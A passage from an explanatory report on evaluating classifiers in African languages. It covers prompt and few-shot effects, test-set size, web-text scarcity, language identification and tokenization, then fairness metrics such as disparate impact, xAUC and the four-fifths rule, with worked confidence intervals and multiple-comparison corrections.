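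A developer with no labelled Igbo texts can't tell which prompt works best in Igbo, so the average accuracy across prompts is a more realistic guide than the best prompt's accuracy. Prompt wording may plausibly matter less in English. If so, reporting the best prompt's accuracy also makes the gap between the two languages look smaller than it would be in practice.

Using one prompt for every model also causes problems, because the best prompt can differ between models. In the IrokoBench tests, Adelani and colleagues got GPT-4o's best inference results from a prompt that explained the task and named the three labels. With that prompt, Gemma 2 27B scored 33.4, no better than guessing. Gemma did best with the two sentences followed by the question "True, False, or Neither?"

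Machine-translating the inference pairs into English before giving them to the models raised Gemma 2 27B's average across African languages from 42.8 to 49.0 but lowered GPT-4o's from 64.3 to 52.1. GPT-4o also fell from 82.3 to 73.8 on pairs translated from French, so the drop wasn't limited to low-resource languages. Whether translation helps seems to depend on how well the model already understands the original language.

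Adding worked examples to the prompt can change the results just as much. With five examples, Gemma 2 27B's intent score in the African languages rose from 35.2 to 56.7, while GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 74.0 to 71.6. Gemini 1.5 Pro's inference score dropped from 62.0 to 35.9, close to guessing. A gap measured without examples may therefore be very different from the one a developer gets with them, especially since examples may also change the English score.

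Where there is enough training data, a fine-tuned encoder can do better than a prompted model. Ojo and colleagues fine-tuned AfroXLMR for several tasks and compared it with GPT-4o in the African languages:

| Task | Fine-tuned AfroXLMR | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 93.7 | 74.0 |
| Sentiment | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| Topic | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| Inference | 61.4 | 64.3 |

(The topic scores are lower than in AfroBench-Lite because they cover more languages and a second dataset, of news articles.)

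On intent classification, AfroXLMR's average across African languages is higher than GPT-4.1's English score of 87.8. So if a developer can collect enough labelled requests, speakers of African languages can get better accuracy than a prompted model gives them. A language gap may remain, though, because an encoder fine-tuned on English requests might do better still. With little training data, prompting can still be more accurate, as it was in the four southern Nigerian languages.

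### How many test texts are enough

In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (June 2026), Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues studied how the size of a test set affects measured accuracy. They tested two encoders, XLM-RoBERTa and AfroXLMR, on random subsets of 50 to 500 pairs from IrokoBench's inference data in 16 languages, and repeated the sampling and testing several times for each size. The encoders didn't learn from the pairs, so the study isn't evidence about how much training data a model needs.

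Accuracy varied most between subsets when each contained 50 to 100 pairs, and the variation levelled off at about 300 pairs. Tiwari and colleagues recommend using at least 300 test examples and reporting how much the score varies between subsets. SIB-200 has 204 test sentences, which is below that minimum.

They also estimated how many examples each language needs. If A(n) is the average accuracy on subsets of size n, the score counts as stable at the smallest n where

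|A(m) − A(n)| ≤ 0.5 percentage points for every larger size m that they tested.

Some of the results were:

| Language | XLM-RoBERTa | AfroXLMR |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 450 | 250 |
| Hausa | 400 | 400 |
| Shona | 200 | 400 |
| Swahili | 300 | 450 |
| Wolof | over 500 | 450 |
| Yorùbá | 250 | 400 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the number of test examples needed depends mainly on the language and the dataset, and that benchmarks should set a different test size for each language. Their results don't support this very well. If the language determined the number, it should be similar for both encoders, but it differs by at least 100 examples in half of the 16 languages.

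They also conclude that small test sets make models look better than they are. In Yorùbá, for example, both encoders' accuracy fell as the subsets grew. But a random subset is as likely to be too easy as too hard, so accuracy averaged over enough subsets would be the same at every size. The fall in Yorùbá may be chance, which could affect both encoders if the researchers tested them on the same few subsets.

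The variation between large subsets also understates the uncertainty, because the subsets overlap. Any two subsets of 500 pairs from a test set of 600 share at least 400 pairs. The score could change more on 500 new pairs, so 300 examples is better treated as a minimum than as a guarantee of a reliable result.

### Checklist for reading a language gap

- Look at both scores as well as the gap, and compare them with what guessing would give. If the gap has shrunk since an earlier model, check whether the English score fell.
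- Find out which languages are in the average and look up the ones you need. If every model is at guessing level in one language, suspect the test data.
- Check whether the texts are translations of the same sentences. If they are, find out whether native speakers reviewed them. If they aren't, some languages may simply have easier texts or a different mix of labels.
- Check whether the score comes from the best prompt or an average over several, and whether English and the African languages had the same number of worked examples.
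- Find out whether the researchers prompted the model or fine-tuned it. For a fine-tuned model, compare the amount of training data in each language.
- Convert the gap into a number of test texts. Two points on SIB-200 is about four sentences.
- Check the model's version and release date, and run a small test of your own if you plan to use a newer one.
- Ask how close the task is to yours. A gap on news topics may be a poor guide to urgent health messages, especially if people mix languages in them.

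## How scarce training text lowers accuracy

The usual explanation for the language gap is that models learn from far less text in African languages than in English. Most of that text starts out as web pages, and every step between the web and the finished model loses some of it. It is harder to establish how much these losses lower accuracy, because languages with little text often have other disadvantages too.

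### Pages nobody wrote or collected

Much of what people say in African languages never appears on the web. Azime and colleagues surveyed native speakers and local technologists in several African countries, and most respondents had trouble finding anything online in their own languages.

Someone also has to collect the pages that do exist. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) explains that its software starts with a list of known websites and follows links from there. The archive leaves out any site that is neither on the list nor reachable from it.

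Only 0.057% of the archive's pages are in an African language, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) by Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria lab that is building models for 40 African languages. The archive recognises only 28 of the continent's 2,000 or more languages, so the figure leaves out pages in the rest.

The lab's AfirkaLLM team has tried to raise the share. In a community campaign, 85 contributors in 19 countries suggested 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points for crawling. Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl then collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains, and the number of African-language pages rose by 343,000. Setswana pages increased by 279% and Luganda pages by 160%. The team credits the campaign, but it compared only two successive crawls, and small counts can rise sharply for other reasons. Most of the 28.75 million pages were apparently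 in other languages, or were labelled as such.

### Pages with the wrong language label

Developers collect Hausa text by selecting the pages that software has labelled as Hausa, so they miss any Hausa page that the software labels as Arabic.

In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested how well language-identification software works on real web text. More than 80 volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, marked the parts of web pages that were in languages they knew. This produced 373,230 labelled lines in 109 languages and dialects. The team then ran eight programs on these lines and on five older test sets.

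GlotLID, the program that covers the most languages, had an average F1 of 68.6 on the web lines, counting only the 96 languages it can recognise. On FLORES+, an updated version of the FLORES-200 translations, it averaged 96.5. The averages cover different languages, so the drop is inexact, but web pages, which are full of names, menus and mixed languages, are clearly harder. GlotLID labelled a French line about Calvin Klein as Northern Sotho, and a line of Uzbek birthday greetings as Hausa. The researchers used another program to remove stray English lines, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona because it mislabelled too many of their lines as English.

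The average gives every language equal weight, although the test has 16,455 lines of Hausa, 62 of Kikuyu and four of Zulu. The test has no lines in Luo, Kamba or Somali. It may also understate how many pages the software misses, because the researchers used existing programs to choose which pages to show the volunteers. A page that all of those programs mislabelled would rarely have reached someone who could read it.

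Data Science for Social Impact says the biggest general-purpose models score about 24 points below specialised tools on CommonLID, but the paper's figures come from a sample of all six test sets combined. On that sample, GlotLID scored 90.6 on African languages and GPT-5 scored 66.6. GlotLID had an advantage because one of the sets consists of Bible translations, and it learned many rarer languages mostly from Bible text. On 76 better-supported languages, GPT-5 was less than two points behind.

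Even an accurate program makes many mistakes when identifying a rare language. GlotLID's false-positive rate on African languages averaged 0.02% across the six test sets. Suppose an archive of a billion pages contains 100,000 in one African language, and a program correctly labels 90% of them but mislabels 0.02% of the other pages as that language. The program will give about 290,000 pages that label, and only 90,000 of them, or 31%, will be in the language.

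### What filtering removes

Developers filter their collections to remove such mistakes. The AfirkaLLM team shortlisted 892,000 pages and kept the 109,062 for which GlotLID and a second program, AfroLID, agreed on the language.

Requiring both programs to agree also removes pages that are in the right language. If each program recognised 80% of the pages in a language, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 64% of those pages would pass. The actual loss may be greater, since AfroLID's average F1 on CommonLID was 43.5 for the 23 languages it covers. Nobody has published how many of the 783,000 rejected pages were in an African language.

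The team combined its pages with text from existing collections to get about 26.6 million documents, then removed roughly 9 million that were too short and 1 million exact duplicates. Very short documents teach a model little, but they are probably more like the comments and text messages people want to classify than long articles are.

Filtering can also change what kind of text is left. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite earlier research in which GlotLID tended to select religious text from the web. A model trained mainly on scripture and sermons in a language may do badly on tweets in that language.

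### The share left for each language

After filtering, the AfirkaLLM collection held 18.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 256 languages. Five languages make up two-thirds of the total, and Afrikaans and Swahili alone make up about half. Another 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each and together account for 0.1%. The whole collection is less than 1% of the size of the text used to pretrain a general-purpose model, which runs to trillions of tokens.

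Worldwide text collections contain very little text in African languages. By Azime and colleagues' count, less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a widely used set of more than 4 billion non-English web documents, are in African languages, while 7% are in French. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) notes that the older multilingual models mBERT, XLM-R and mT5 also learned from few African languages, only a handful of the more than 100 languages each was trained on.

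Developers can repeat text in rarer languages to increase its share of the training data. Princeton's developers sampled 19 languages as evenly as they could for *Lugha-Llama*, a model adapted to African languages, but repeated the rarest text at most four times. That much repetition can't make up for a severe shortage. In the AfirkaLLM collection, a language with a million tokens would still supply only four million, while Swahili has about 3.5 billion.

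### How text becomes tokens

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers usually build this list by merging sequences of letters that occur often in a sample of text. Common English words therefore tend to be single tokens, while words in languages with little text in the sample are split into several.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has a sentence that shows the difference:

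- English: "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights."
- Swahili: "Watu wote wamezaliwa huru, hadhi na haki zao ni sawa."

The English word "born" is common enough to be a single token. The Swahili word "wamezaliwa" combines "wa" (they), "me" (have) and "zaliwa" (be born). A tokenizer with few Swahili tokens in its vocabulary might split it into "wam", "ez", "ali" and "wa", which don't match those parts. *Introducing Syllable Tokenization for Low-resource Languages* (2024) proposes splitting Swahili words after each vowel, which would give "wa", "me", "za", "li" and "wa".

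Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted tokens in the FLORES translations. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the average numbers of tokens per word were:

| Language | Tokens per word |
|---|---|
| English | 1.22 |
| Hausa | 1.64 |
| Wolof | 1.85 |
| Swahili | 1.87 |
| Yorùbá | 2.26 |
| Zulu | 2.75 |
| Amharic | 8.97 |

Swahili averages 1.54 times as many tokens per word as English, but it often needs fewer words. Somide's conclusion that Swahili speakers need 1.54 times as many tokens to express the same meaning doesn't account for this. The sentence from the Declaration has 12 words in English and 10 in Swahili. At the average rates, it would take about 15 tokens in English and 19 in Swahili, or about 28% more.

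Amharic's rate is so high mainly because of its script. A tokenizer whose list includes little of a script may split each letter into bytes, the units in which computers store text, and an Amharic letter takes up three bytes. Developers can avoid this by including more of the script in the list. Gemma 4's tokenizer uses only 3.04 tokens per Amharic word.

If a classifier reads only the beginning of a long text, needing more tokens per word can lower its accuracy because less of the text fits. Developers often set a limit, such as 128 tokens. At GPT-5's rates, that would be about 105 words of English, 68 of Swahili or 14 of Amharic.

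### Token counts and accuracy

In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared token counts with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. They fitted a straight line relating accuracy to tokens per word for each combination of ten models and five school and university subjects. All 50 lines showed lower accuracy with more tokens per word. The slope was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. It was steepest for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where each extra token per word was associated with an 18.5 percentage point drop in accuracy.

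All fifty lines slope in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be. Every line uses the same languages, and a language that is hard for one model is often hard for the others. The published statistics also imply 17 data points per line instead of 16. If the extra point is English, which has few tokens per word and high scores, it would make the slopes steeper.

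Somide found almost no sign of the same relationship in GPT-4o's scores on knowledge questions, inference and maths in 15 African languages. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship. GPT-4o averaged 59.3 in Amharic and 37.0 in Wolof, although Amharic needs almost five times as many tokens per word. This is broadly consistent with the results of Lundin and colleagues, who found negative slopes for GPT-4o in all five subjects, but none that was significant after the correction.

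Neither study can separate the effect of the tokens from that of the training text, because a language with little text usually gets a poor set of tokens and also gives the model less to learn from. Somide nevertheless suggests that developers can switch to a model with a more efficient tokenizer without worrying about accuracy. Comparing languages within one model doesn't test that, so a developer would have to measure both models' accuracy in the language they plan to use.

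### Data size and accuracy

Azime and colleagues tested the relationship with training text more directly. They compared the amount of FineWeb2 text in each of the 14 AfroBench-Lite languages with GPT-4o's scores in that language, both relative to English. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if the order is the same in both, was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation.

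Fourteen languages is a small sample, and the researchers urge caution. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with a true correlation from about 0.57 to 0.95 for topic classification and from 0.15 to 0.88 for translation. FineWeb2 is also only a stand-in for GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published. Software sorted FineWeb2 by language, so a language it often fails to recognize will seem to have less text than it does.

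Languages with different amounts of training text also differ in other ways that could affect accuracy. Azime and colleagues suspect that Amharic's script lowers its translation score and that faulty FLORES translations lower Yorùbá's. A model can also apply what it learns from one language to a closely related one, so text in Xhosa may improve its accuracy in Zulu.

Training text in a related language may largely make up for missing text. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models to label tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. AfroXLMR, which had no Tigrinya in its pretraining, scored 74.52 on Tigrinya tweets. A version that had learned from Tigrinya scored 76.27, less than two points higher. The gap was probably small because AfroXLMR had learned from Amharic, which is related to Tigrinya and uses the same script.

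### When a whole script is missing

The same study offers a closer test of whether missing text lowers accuracy. AfriBERTa's pretraining included no text in Arabic script, the main script of the Algerian and Moroccan tweets. Muhammad and colleagues reported these scores for models fine-tuned on one language at a time (the last column averages their results for the other languages):

| Model | Algerian Arabic (716 training tweets) | Moroccan Arabic (3,240 training tweets) | Average of the other 13 languages |
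|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 30.48 | 67.93 | 77.14 |
| AfriTeVa V2 | 25.25 | 76.71 | 73.54 |
| AfroXLMR | 61.18 | 80.16 | 77.75 |

On Algerian Arabic, AfriBERTa scores 31 points lower than AfroXLMR, about what guessing among three labels would give. The two models are almost equal on the other 13 languages, so AfriBERTa is unlikely to be simply the worse model.

But Algerian Arabic also has by far the smallest training set in the study, and AfriTeVa V2's results suggest that this matters a lot. That model came within four points of AfroXLMR on Moroccan Arabic, so Arabic script doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle, yet it did even worse than AfriBERTa on Algerian Arabic. Adding labelled tweets in other languages also helped. When the researchers fine-tuned the larger-coverage version of AfroXLMR on all 15 languages together, its Algerian score rose from 53.52 to 63.31, while its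 Moroccan score rose by less than a point.

Moroccan Arabic gives a better estimate of how much the lack of Arabic script in AfriBERTa's pretraining text lowers its accuracy, because it has more than four times as many training tweets as Algerian Arabic. AfriBERTa was 12 points behind AfroXLMR on Moroccan Arabic. That gap may understate the effect, because some of the Moroccan data is in Latin script, which AfriBERTa's pretraining text did include. The 31-point gap on Algerian Arabic probably reflects both the missing script and the shortage of labelled tweets, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

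### Groups who write the same language

A shortage of text in a language can't by itself explain a gap between ethnic groups who write in that language. For example, Swahili answers from Kikuyu and Luo respondents go through the same tokenizer and model, and Swahili has more training text than almost any other African language.

A shortage of some kinds of Swahili text could still affect one ethnic group more than another. If members of one community mix in more words from their own language, their way of writing may be rare in the training text, and language-identification software may reject more of what they write. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that such software does worse on non-standard varieties of English. Researchers can't tell from the size of a Swahili collection whether one group is affected more, because web pages rarely record the writer's ethnic group.

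## Calculating a gap between groups and its uncertainty

A tester has to show that a classifier treats two communities' Swahili differently before asking why. To do this, the tester makes a confusion table for each group and compares the tables. There are several ways to compare them, and the same classifier can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. If one of the groups is small, the gap may be due to chance.

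### Comparing how often each group gets a "yes"

The disparate impact ratio compares positive-prediction rates, the shares of each group's texts that the classifier labels "yes":

disparate impact ratio = positive-prediction rate of group B / positive-prediction rate of group A

If the classifier labels 30% of group B's texts "yes" and 40% of group A's, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. Because the ratio uses only the classifier's labels, a tester can calculate it for texts that nobody has annotated, but it can't show whether any of those labels are wrong.

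A ratio below 1 can be good or bad for group B, depending on what a "yes" leads to. If a clinic first answers the messages labelled "yes", group B's patients wait longer. If a platform removes posts labelled "yes" for hate speech, group B loses fewer posts.

The ratio also depends on which label the tester counts as "yes". Suppose a moderation system accepts 90% of one community's posts and 95% of another's. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.95, which is close to 1, but the ratio of removal rates is 2, because the system removes 10% of the first community's posts and 5% of the second's. The difference between the rates is 5 percentage points either way, so it makes sense to report it along with the ratio. The difference can also be calculated when group A's rate is zero, whereas the ratio is then undefined. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) raises this problem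 for very small groups.

### Comparing errors

Two other measures compare the classifier's labels with the correct ones:

true-positive gap = true-positive rate of A − true-positive rate of B

false-positive gap = false-positive rate of A − false-positive rate of B

The first gap shows whether the anxiety classifier finds highly anxious people equally often in both groups, and the second shows whether it wrongly flags calm people equally often.

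In fairness papers, "demographic parity" means no gap between groups in positive-prediction rates, "equal opportunity" means no gap in true-positive rates, and "equalised odds" means no gap in either true-positive or false-positive rates. Some studies check more than one. For example, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) report both demographic parity and equalised odds in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*.

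### Two examples in which the measures disagree

Suppose that two groups have 200 people each. The classifier has a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30% in both, but the groups have different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose correct label is "yes" | 100 | 60 |
| Correct "yes" labels (70% of those people) | 70 | 42 |
| Wrong "yes" labels (30% of the others) | 30 | 42 |
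| All "yes" labels | 100 | 84 |
| Positive-prediction rate | 50% | 42% |

The disparate impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84, although the error rates are equal. The classifier labels people "yes" less often in group B because fewer people there have the trait. A perfect classifier would label 100 people "yes" in group A and 60 in group B, for a ratio of 0.60. So on these groups, improving the classifier would move the ratio further from 1.

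In the second example, the classifier assigns "yes" at random to 50% of group A and 60% of group B, regardless of the true labels. The ratio of these rates is 1.2. The AUC within each group is 0.5, as it is for any random guessing, so a tester who compared only the two AUCs would find no gap.

The error rates do show a gap. In group A, the classifier assigns "yes" to half of the people who should get it and half of those who shouldn't. In group B, both figures are 60%, so both gaps are 10 points. A real classifier could behave like this if it reacted to a word that is unrelated to anxiety but that group B uses more often.

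### Comparing rankings

Some services use scores to put people in order, for instance to decide which messages a nurse reads first. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure for this situation called xAUC. It works like AUC, except that the "yes" text and the "no" text come from different groups:

xAUC(A, B) = the chance that a random "yes" text from A scores above a random "no" text from B

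ΔxAUC = xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, A)

ΔxAUC compares how often group A's "yes" texts outrank group B's "no" texts with how often B's "yes" texts outrank A's "no" texts. To calculate xAUC(A, B), the tester pairs every "yes" text from A with every "no" text from B and finds the share of pairs in which the "yes" text has the higher score.

Suppose group A's "yes" texts score 0.8 and 0.6 and its "no" texts score 0.5 and 0.3. Group B's texts are equally clear, but the classifier scores them all 0.2 lower, so its "yes" texts get 0.6 and 0.4 and its "no" texts 0.3 and 0.1. The AUC within each group is 1. Both of A's "yes" texts outscore both of B's "no" texts, so xAUC(A, B) is also 1. B's "yes" texts outscore A's "no" texts in only three of the four pairs, because 0.4 is below 0.5, so xAUC(B, A) is 0.75. The difference, ΔxAUC, is 0.25. If high scores bring help, group A benefits from this gap.

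Kallus and Zhou found a large gap of this kind in data from COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They trained their own model on the data to give higher scores to people less likely to reoffend. The AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so the model seemed slightly better for Black defendants. But a Black defendant who hadn't reoffended outranked a white defendant who had committed another violent crime only 60.4% of the time. With the races swapped, the figure was 81.3%. The standard errors were about two points, so the 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

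Kallus and Zhou caution that ΔxAUC does not account for base rates. It compares a random "yes" person with a random "no" person, however common each kind is in their group. A tester who calls a gap unfair is therefore assuming that such people should face the same risk of misranking even if the groups' base rates differ.

ΔxAUC is less informative for a prompted model that replies only "yes" or "no", because most pairs are ties. If each tie counts as half, ΔxAUC is the average of the true-positive gap and the false-positive gap. It is 0 in the first example above and −0.10 in the second.

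### Finding the group furthest from the average

A ratio compares two groups, but a country like Kenya has dozens. The fairness violation score covers any number of groups by looking for the one that differs most from the whole population. In their experiments, Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, calculate it as:

fairness violation = the largest difference, ignoring its sign, between any group's positive-prediction rate and the overall positive-prediction rate

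In the earlier example, the rates were 50% for Kikuyu and Kamba texts, 40% for Luo texts and 60% for Somali texts. Comparing Bantu with non-Bantu groups missed the gap, but the score is 0.10 because the Luo and Somali rates are each 10 points from the overall rate of 50%. The score alone doesn't show which group differs or whether its rate is too high or too low, so a tester should report those too.

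The score can also understate a gap that involves a large group, because a large group strongly influences the overall rate. If 90% of the texts come from a group with a rate of 50% and the rest from a group with a rate of 30%, the overall rate is 48%. The small group is then 18 points below the overall rate but 20 points below the large group's rate.

Papers use the same name for different formulas, so it is safer to go by the formula than by the name. Oketch and colleagues calculate their fairness violation scores for the Kenyan data from true-positive rates, a version that Yang and colleagues' framework also allows. In the first example above, the score is 0.04 with positive-prediction rates and 0 with true-positive rates. Bauer and colleagues describe "counterfactual fairness" as getting the same output when only the group in a text changes, but the formula they print for it is the one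 for demographic parity.

### The four-fifths rule

Many testers judge the disparate impact ratio by the four-fifths rule, which comes from US guidelines on hiring. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice jointly adopted the guidelines, which date from August 1978.

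Under the version of the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an employer divides the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer hires 50% of one group's applicants and 35% of another's, the ratio is 0.70 and the agencies would want an explanation.

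Because the highest rate is always in the denominator, the ratio can't exceed 1, and the rule needs no upper bound. Fairness researchers often choose the denominator in advance, usually the rate of the group they consider privileged, so their ratios can exceed 1. The upper bound that matches the lower bound of 0.80 is 1 / 0.80 = 1.25.

Oketch and colleagues use 1.2 instead, perhaps because it is as far above 1 as 0.8 is below it. But that makes the test stricter for ratios above 1 than for ratios below 1, so the result can depend on which group's rate is the numerator, and it shouldn't. For example, rates of 60% and 50% give a ratio of 1.2 in one order and 0.83 in the other, and 0.83 passes the four-fifths rule.

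The rule is only a rough first check, even in US hiring. Under the guidelines, agencies may act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger one if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may look at results from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere. An employer may also keep a test with an adverse impact after validating it, for instance by showing that scores predict job performance. If an equally valid test has less adverse impact, the employer should use that one.

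The EEOC plans to withdraw from the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, and the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The withdrawal would make little difference to someone testing a Swahili classifier in Kenya, where the four-fifths rule is just a convention that researchers have borrowed.

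### Calculating a confidence interval

A test covers only a sample of the people who might use a classifier, and another sample would give a different ratio. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true ratio. If researchers repeated a study many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true ratio.

The Kenyan survey had 242 Kamba respondents and 1,928 others. Suppose a classifier says "yes" to 50% of the Kamba respondents and 60% of the others, so the ratio of others to Kamba is 1.20. A ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so the usual method works with its natural logarithm (ln). If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes, the standard error is:

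standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(1 − p₁) / (n₁ × p₁) + (1 − p₂) / (n₂ × p₂)]

The calculation has four steps:

1. The Kamba part is 0.5 / (242 × 0.5) = 0.00413, and the part for everyone else is 0.4 / (1,928 × 0.6) = 0.00035.
2. The standard error is √0.00448 = 0.0669. Multiplying it by 1.96, the value for a 95% interval, gives 0.131.
3. The logarithm of 1.20 is 0.182. Subtracting and adding 0.131 gives 0.051 and 0.313.
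4. Undoing the logarithm gives an interval from 1.05 to 1.37.

The interval doesn't include 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But it includes values above and below 1.25, so the tester can't tell whether the true ratio passes the four-fifths rule. If the measured ratio stayed at 1.20, the tester would need about 3,800 people in each group for the whole interval to fall below 1.25.

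If the small group has only 20 people, its part in step 1 grows to 0.05. The standard error becomes 0.224, and the interval runs from 0.77 to 1.86. The same ratio of 1.20 is then compatible with no gap, a gap in the opposite direction, or the others getting a "yes" almost twice as often.

The small group accounts for most of the uncertainty in both cases. Even with an unlimited number of other respondents, 242 Kamba respondents would give an interval from 1.06 to 1.36, hardly narrower than before. A tester with money for more interviews would reduce the uncertainty most by interviewing more people from the smallest group.

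A tester who applies the four-fifths rule to small groups without an interval will fail many fair classifiers. Suppose the true rate is 50% in both groups, and the large group's measured rate is also 50%. With 20 people in the small group, the ratio of the measured rates will fall below 0.80 or above 1.25 about 26% of the time. With 242 people, this happens about once in a thousand tests.

### Intervals for other measures

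For the difference between two rates, the simplest method is the Wald interval:

difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂]

This gives an interval of 3 to 17 points for the gap between the 242 Kamba respondents and the 1,928 others. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (2024) uses this kind of interval but notes that better methods exist for small samples.

A tester should calculate an interval for the gap itself, because checking whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap can be misleading. In the second worked example, with 200 people in each group, the intervals are 43% to 57% for group A and 53% to 67% for group B. These overlap, but the interval for the gap runs from 0.3 to 19.7 points, which excludes zero.

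Error rates are less certain than positive-prediction rates, because each uses only part of the data. If 10 people in a group of 20 should get a "yes", the true-positive rate depends on those 10. If the classifier finds all 10, the simple formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson method gives 72% to 100%. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing model performance across subgroups, uses this method for accuracy and similar rates.

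DeLong's method is standard for AUC and xAUC, but it is unreliable for small samples. *meval* switches to Newcombe's method for AUC in groups of 50 or fewer.

Bootstrapping can estimate the uncertainty of a gap in almost any measure. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the test data, putting each person back after each draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The tester repeats this thousands of times and recalculates the gap for each sample. The range containing the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections in early-warning systems, used 5,000 samples for each of its 216 intervals, and one of its groups had only 42 people.

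*Fairness Theatre* kept each method's learned settings fixed during the resampling, so its intervals leave out the variation from retraining. This matters for fine-tuned encoders because two training runs on the same data can give different labels. A tester who wants to judge the training method, and not just one finished model, needs to repeat the training too.

The tester should also resample people rather than texts when some people have written several texts. Texts by the same person tend to resemble each other, so 400 texts from 100 people contain less information than 400 texts from 400 people.

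### Testing many gaps at once

Even a perfectly fair classifier will seem to have a gap if someone makes enough comparisons, because about one 95% interval in 20 excludes equality by chance. Five ethnic groups, four tasks and four models make 80 comparisons, so the tester should expect about four false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each may have only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and the multiplier in the interval rises from 1.96 to 3.02. The interval for the ratio of 1.20 with 242 Kamba respondents then widens to between 0.98 and 1.47. Because this interval includes 1, a gap that looked clear on its own is no longer convincing as one of 20 comparisons.

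The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it can miss real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The tester calculates a p-value for each gap, which is the chance of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 comparisons, the limit is 0.25% for the smallest p-value, 0.5% for the second, 0.75% for the third, and so on. The tester finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then reports that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value. The ratio of 1.20 has a p-value of about 0.65%, so it would be reported if two other comparisons had smaller p-values.

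Either method works only if the tester counts every comparison, including the unreported ones. Someone who tries 20 groupings and publishes the most striking one has made 20 comparisons. Choosing the main groups and measures before looking at the results keeps the number of comparisons down.

Chance alone can raise the fairness violation score, because the score always picks out the most extreme group. If a classifier has the same 50% rate for ten groups and the test includes 50 people from each, the score will typically be about 0.12 by chance. Smaller groups make this worse. If a subgroup has only one person who should get a "yes", its true-positive rate must be 0% or 100%. A tester can see how much of the score is due to chance by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the score each time.

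### Groups that overlap

A classifier can treat ethnic groups equally on average and men and women equally on average, yet still treat some combinations differently. Suppose a test includes equal numbers of these four groups, with the following positive-prediction rates:

| | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamba | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Luo | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Kamba and Luo | 50% | 50% | 50% |

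There is no gap by ethnic group or gender alone, but Kamba women get a "yes" 20 percentage points less often than Kamba men. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Yang and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a classifier that treats all the combinations equally also treats the larger groups equally.

Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Five attributes with two values each, such as gender and high or low income, give 10 groups based on one attribute, 32 based on all five, and 243 based on any number of attributes, counting the whole population as one group. Many of these groups will have few people or none, and Yang and colleagues suspect that no method can avoid depending on the size of the smallest group.

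One response is to multiply each group's difference by its share of the data, an approach that Yang and colleagues take from earlier work. In a sample of 2,170, a gap of 30 points for a group of 20 people counts for less than a gap of 3 points for a group of 600. This makes the score more stable, but a classifier can perform very badly for a small group and still score well, which defeats much of the purpose of the test for ethnic minorities.

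*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) also uses a weighted score, for online comments that mention one or more religions. It compares false-positive rates between every pair of groups instead of comparing each group with the average. The groups overlap because a comment can mention both Christianity and Judaism, just as a post about Luo and Kikuyu politicians belongs to both target groups. The interval formulas above apply only when groups don't overlap. Bootstrapping whole posts works for overlapping groups because a post stays in both groups whenever it is drawn.

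### Pooling estimates across small groups

Partial pooling is a compromise between merging small groups and reporting each one on its own. It keeps the groups separate but moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, more strongly if the group is small:

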